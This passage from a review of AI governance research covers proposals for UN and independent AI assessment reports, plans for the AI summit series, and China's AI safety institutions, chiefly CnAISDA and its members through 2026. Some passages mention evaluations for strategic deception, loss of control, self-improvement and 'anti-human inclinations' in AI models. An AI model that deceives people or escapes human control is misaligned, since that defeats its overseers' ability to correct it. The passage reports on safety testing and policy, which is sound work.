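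The British-led report covered only advanced AI and its risks, involved a few dozen mostly wealthy countries, and had a one-year mandate. The UN was planning its own scientific panel at the same time. Pouget and colleagues argue that no single process can do everything governments want. Involving more countries makes an assessment more legitimate but slower. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but leaves out the latest results, many of which companies keep private.

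Pouget and colleagues compare three models for a UN process. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), representatives of 195 countries approve a summary line by line. This secures political support, but each cycle takes five to seven years. The UN's biodiversity panel is more flexible and accepts a wider range of evidence. The UN's committee on atomic radiation leaves the conclusions to scientists, and governments review drafts without approving them. Pouget and colleagues think this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

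They recommend two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved as on the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. The two organisations could share advisers and data, but neither would have to wait for the other. Pouget and colleagues rate three possible hosts for the independent report:

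| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resilience to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AISIs | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental body | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They don't choose between the three. The Network's "strong" rating reflected its small, friendly membership and technical focus, but the rating now looks generous given the upheaval at the American centre. Araujo and colleagues, writing two months later, favoured combining some of the work under the Network and a more representative body such as the UN. That would require closer ties than Pouget and colleagues recommended, who feared that delays or political pressure at the UN could affect the independent report.

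The UN created its scientific panel on AI by resolution in August 2025 (The Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, 2025). The panel's 40 researchers released their first assessment less than a year later, on 1 July 2026 (Finlay, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). This was much faster than the cycle Pouget and colleagues had proposed for the UN.

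### The summit series

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) considers how to continue the meetings that began at Bletchley. Guest is again one of many authors, and the paper carries a similar disclaimer. It was written before the Paris summit of February 2025, which more than 90 countries were due to attend, compared with 28 participants at Bletchley. France had also added subjects such as culture and the future of work, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues worried that the series would lose its focus on the most capable systems.

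Velasco and colleagues' main proposal is to divide each summit into two tracks. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, with leading companies as observers, while a larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. They suggest a core group of 16 members, including the United States, China, India and the EU. They also warn that relying too heavily on the Network of AISIs could make China feel excluded.

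The other proposals are meant to preserve continuity between hosts. Summits would take place once a year, with technical meetings in between. Countries would bid two years ahead to host, and the location would rotate between regions. Three successive hosts would plan the agenda together, and a small permanent staff would keep records and follow up on promises. Velasco and colleagues want to keep this structure light because they credit much of the early summits' success to the personal commitment of host governments, which might lose interest if they could no longer shape the event.

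## China's AI safety institutions

Governments and researchers who want to involve China in this work need to know how its approach to AI differs from their own, and which Chinese institutions to contact. Guest worked on both questions in late 2024, shortly before China launched its official counterpart to the AISIs.

### American and Chinese approaches

In *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap* (2024), written for the American research organisation RAND, Guest and Kevin Wei compared how the United States and China govern general-purpose AI. They found that the two countries differ in the focus of their domestic rules, the principles behind those rules, and how they try to put international governance into practice. They thought the countries might need to cooperate on global risks from AI, and that understanding these differences could help.

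A later paper by Singer and colleagues, including Guest, gives Chinese examples of each point. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to test their models mainly for politically sensitive content. An earlier draft of the rules was more restrictive, but the final version puts equal emphasis on development and security. China has traditionally preferred to work through the United Nations on international governance. The US part of any comparison from December 2024 soon needed updating, because Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025.

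Siddiqui and colleagues found overlap between American and Chinese policy documents. That overlap is compatible with these differences, since governments can worry about the same risks and still regulate different things.

### The search for counterparts

When Elmgren and Guest published *Chinese AISI Counterparts* in October 2024, China had no official AI safety institute (AISI), though there were rumours that it would create one. They looked for government-linked Chinese institutions that already did work similar to that of the British and American institutes, so that foreign AISIs would know whom to approach and what to discuss.

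They searched open sources in three ways. They read English-language reports on Chinese AI governance, including those by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. They searched Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou in Mandarin for two translations of "AI safety institute", and for "AI safety" together with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They then ran similar searches on Chinese government websites.

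To qualify, an institution had to be part of the government or closely linked to it, and perform at least one of the three core AISI functions (research, standards and cooperation). If this work was only a small part of what the institution did, Elmgren and Guest wanted more than one sign of it, such as several publications. These criteria excluded most university and company researchers. The method favours institutions that publicise their work, and it shows more about which subjects they test than how well they test them.

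Translation was another difficulty, because the Mandarin word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When the Chinese Communist Party calls for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it has historically been more concerned with national security and state control than with the technical safety of AI systems. Elmgren and Guest therefore describe what each institution actually does instead of relying on the label. They recommended five institutions, four of which later became part of CnAISDA:

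| Institution | Core functions performed | Recommended for | Part of CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank | All three | Evaluations | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution | All three | Research, evaluations and cooperation | Yes |
| TC260, a committee of the national standards body | Standards | Standards | No |
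| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | Cooperation | Cooperation | Yes, through Tsinghua |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institution | All three | Cooperation | Yes |

CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform tests for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also checks models' answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". These last two checks might reflect concern about losing control of AI. CAICT probably has a lot of influence over companies, because it manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a large industry group.

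Shanghai AI Lab had built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The lab had done less international work but planned to do more.

TC260 published a voluntary framework that covers risks from bias to loss of human control. But extreme risks can get less attention as its rules become more authoritative. Its February 2024 guidance on testing generative AI encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, but set no tests for them. A later draft national standard, which would have more authority than the guidance, omitted these risks.

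The Tsinghua institute does policy research, so it is less like an AISI. Elmgren and Guest chose it for its international forum, its part in track II dialogues and its well-connected leaders. They recommended BAAI for similar reasons, since its annual conference brings Chinese and foreign safety researchers together. BAAI's own evaluation platform checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it would help with cyberattacks, but not whether it could escape human control.

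Elmgren and Guest advised against partnering with two other important institutions. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public, so it would probably be the body to block a dangerous model. But it is also China's main online censor. Peng Cheng Lab's director has written in detail about losing control of AI, but the lab has close links to the Chinese military.

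CnAISDA's membership offers a partial test of these choices. According to an August 2025 note in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, IAPS's web summary of the study, most members appear in the paper. But Elmgren and Guest had assessed only four of the eight as possible counterparts, if Tsinghua is counted through its institute. The other four are Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The study mostly excluded academic groups, which explains some of these gaps.

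The study therefore identified China's main centres of safety work better than it predicted which institutions would join an official body. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest had thought it plausible that China would establish a single official counterpart. China did so, but built it out of existing institutions.

### How CnAISDA came about

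Singer and colleagues published the first detailed account of CnAISDA in June 2025, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

They trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2021, a government advisory body chaired by Xue Lan, who now leads the Tsinghua institute, published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. In 2023, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

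The Safe AI Forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety involved some of the same people. At the first meeting, in Oxford in October 2023, participants warned that uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity" and called for coordinated action. BAAI co-hosted the second, in Beijing, and its staff signed the first three statements. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, is a main convener, and Xue signed two of the three statements. Both later became leading figures in CnAISDA. Guest, Aird and Heide hoped unofficial talks would have this kind of influence, but the overlap doesn't show that the talks caused CnAISDA, since several participants were already worried about AI.

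The new British and American institutes gave these experts a model. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about creating a Chinese AISI. A month later the party leadership set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it would cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the official institute.

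In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a Chinese AI safety "network". CnAISDA made its public debut on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit, according to the Institute for AI International Governance (2025). Singer and colleagues could not establish which government department had approved CnAISDA, although they suspected the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency.

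### A network that faces outward

The network structure let the government avoid choosing a winner among the competing institutions. Each member keeps its own work and identity, and Tsinghua provides the network's address and phone number. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to find CCID among the members, because it had little connection to AI safety. CCID might provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent the interests of developers.

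CnAISDA's main role is to speak for China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself, though several members do. Its founding document proposes a central role for the UN, with AISIs sharing good practice. It also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. "Safety" comes before "development" in the organization's English name and after it in the Mandarin one.

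Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became CnAISDA's main public champion, wrote that CnAISDA had government support. Its exact relationship with the government was unclear, as were its resources. It appeared to have no budget, researchers or other staff of its own, while the British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Elmgren and Guest had earlier treated an English-only website as a reason to doubt that another group, Zeng's Chinese AI Safety Network, was a real centre of activity in China.

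DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, had reached similar conclusions before the launch. In *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, Meinhardt and Webster (2025) found no clear leader of CnAISDA and no sign that it was a formal government office, though some members belonged to ministries and all were under state supervision. They noted that the member list left out new safety institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. They put more weight than Singer and colleagues on China's exclusion from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they thought was at least partly due to China's lack of an AISI, and they saw CnAISDA as a way for China to get "a seat at the table".

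### Can safety ideas spread without a treaty?

Singer and colleagues use CnAISDA to argue that ideas about AI safety can spread between rival political systems without a treaty. Chinese experts encountered these ideas abroad, combined them with existing domestic concerns, and adapted them to what their government wanted. No agreement required China to create an AISI, and the one it created differs considerably from the British original.

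At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. In December 2024, the industry alliance that CAICT manages released a Chinese version of the commitments. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

Singer and colleagues conclude that safety principles rooted in domestic institutions may be more resilient than a rigid international framework. They advise foreigners to focus less on formal structures and more on helping China adopt shared technical concerns for its own reasons. CHARTS, by contrast, relied on inspections and limits on training runs.

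The argument applies only to ideas that complement national interests. CnAISDA gave China a voice abroad with little sacrifice and placed no limits on Chinese developers. Blocking a valuable model because it failed a safety test would be a much greater sacrifice, and Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's international work had not yet led to substantial domestic safety policy. So far, their evidence shows that measures requiring little sacrifice can spread this way, but it is weaker for more demanding ones.

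They also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Meinhardt and Webster's account suggests that the International Network helped create this motive by admitting countries with an AISI and leaving China out. If so, formal international institutions mattered more than the argument implies. Informal adoption, like unofficial dialogues, also has the weakness that other countries have no right to check whether a government follows through.

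There was some evidence that the experts were influencing policy. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought the session might lead to regulation, but said only that the CnAISDA group may have influenced it.

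### The World AI Conference as a test

Singer and colleagues named the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of how seriously China's leaders would discuss frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) reported the result that October in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a shorter article largely based on the Carnegie paper.

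Companies renewed the December commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. But DeepSeek, whose R1 model had made it China's most closely watched developer, did not take part. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although companies elsewhere also had a mixed record.

Shanghai AI Lab produced the most substantial work. With Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing frontier risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. The tests covered dangers that Chinese evaluators had paid little attention to, such as strategic deception. The lab used the British institute's Inspect software. This is a better example of ideas spreading without a treaty than CnAISDA, because the lab adopted a working method as well as an institutional label.

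Government support became somewhat clearer when an official from the National Development and Reform Commission publicly confirmed it. But Premier Li Qiang used the conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China's international efforts increasingly focused on spreading the use of AI. Relations with the United States were another obstacle. In March 2025 the US government had put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations and discourages other contact. Elmgren and colleagues concluded that safety was still secondary to growth and that CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on global-scale risks.

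### CnAISDA and its members in 2026

China's leaders discussed these risks more directly at the next World AI Conference. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping said there that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A day earlier, 29 countries had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

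CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on safety evaluations, standards and cooperation on 18 July. The Institute for AI International Governance (2026) reported more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of frontier AI. CnAISDA still had the same eight members and was still mainly a place for them to meet foreign counterparts. The technical work presented came from two of them. Tsinghua presented safety benchmarks and automated evaluations, and a Shanghai AI Lab researcher presented a way to rate the maturity of an organisation's safety practices.

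TC260 is the one recommended counterpart outside CnAISDA. At its AI safety working group's meeting in May, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

Experts who attended the July conference disagreed about how significant these institutions are. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo suggests that foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese AISI. Beijing often governs strategic technologies through overlapping institutions, and Triolo sees a useful division of labour emerging. Shanghai AI Lab builds the tests, while institutions in Beijing work out which risks matter and how to govern them. But the lab also develops its own models, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access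 to companies' models before release.

Alvin Wang Graylin is more sceptical, saying that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as following the rules and that regulators still care most about controlling information. Graylin therefore expects proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI to get further than those about loss of control.

Others distrust the outreach itself. After Xue and Zeng joined a panel by video with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Wong (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, described their participation as part of a Chinese campaign to shape global AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an analysis presenting China's AI diplomacy as an attempt to spread its model of state control. Guest and his co-authors judge the government's motives less harshly, though they also doubt that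 safety was its main reason for backing CnAISDA. They do, however, consider the experts' concern about catastrophic risks genuine.

China's domestic system for managing these risks was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The party leadership had set a similar goal more than two years earlier.
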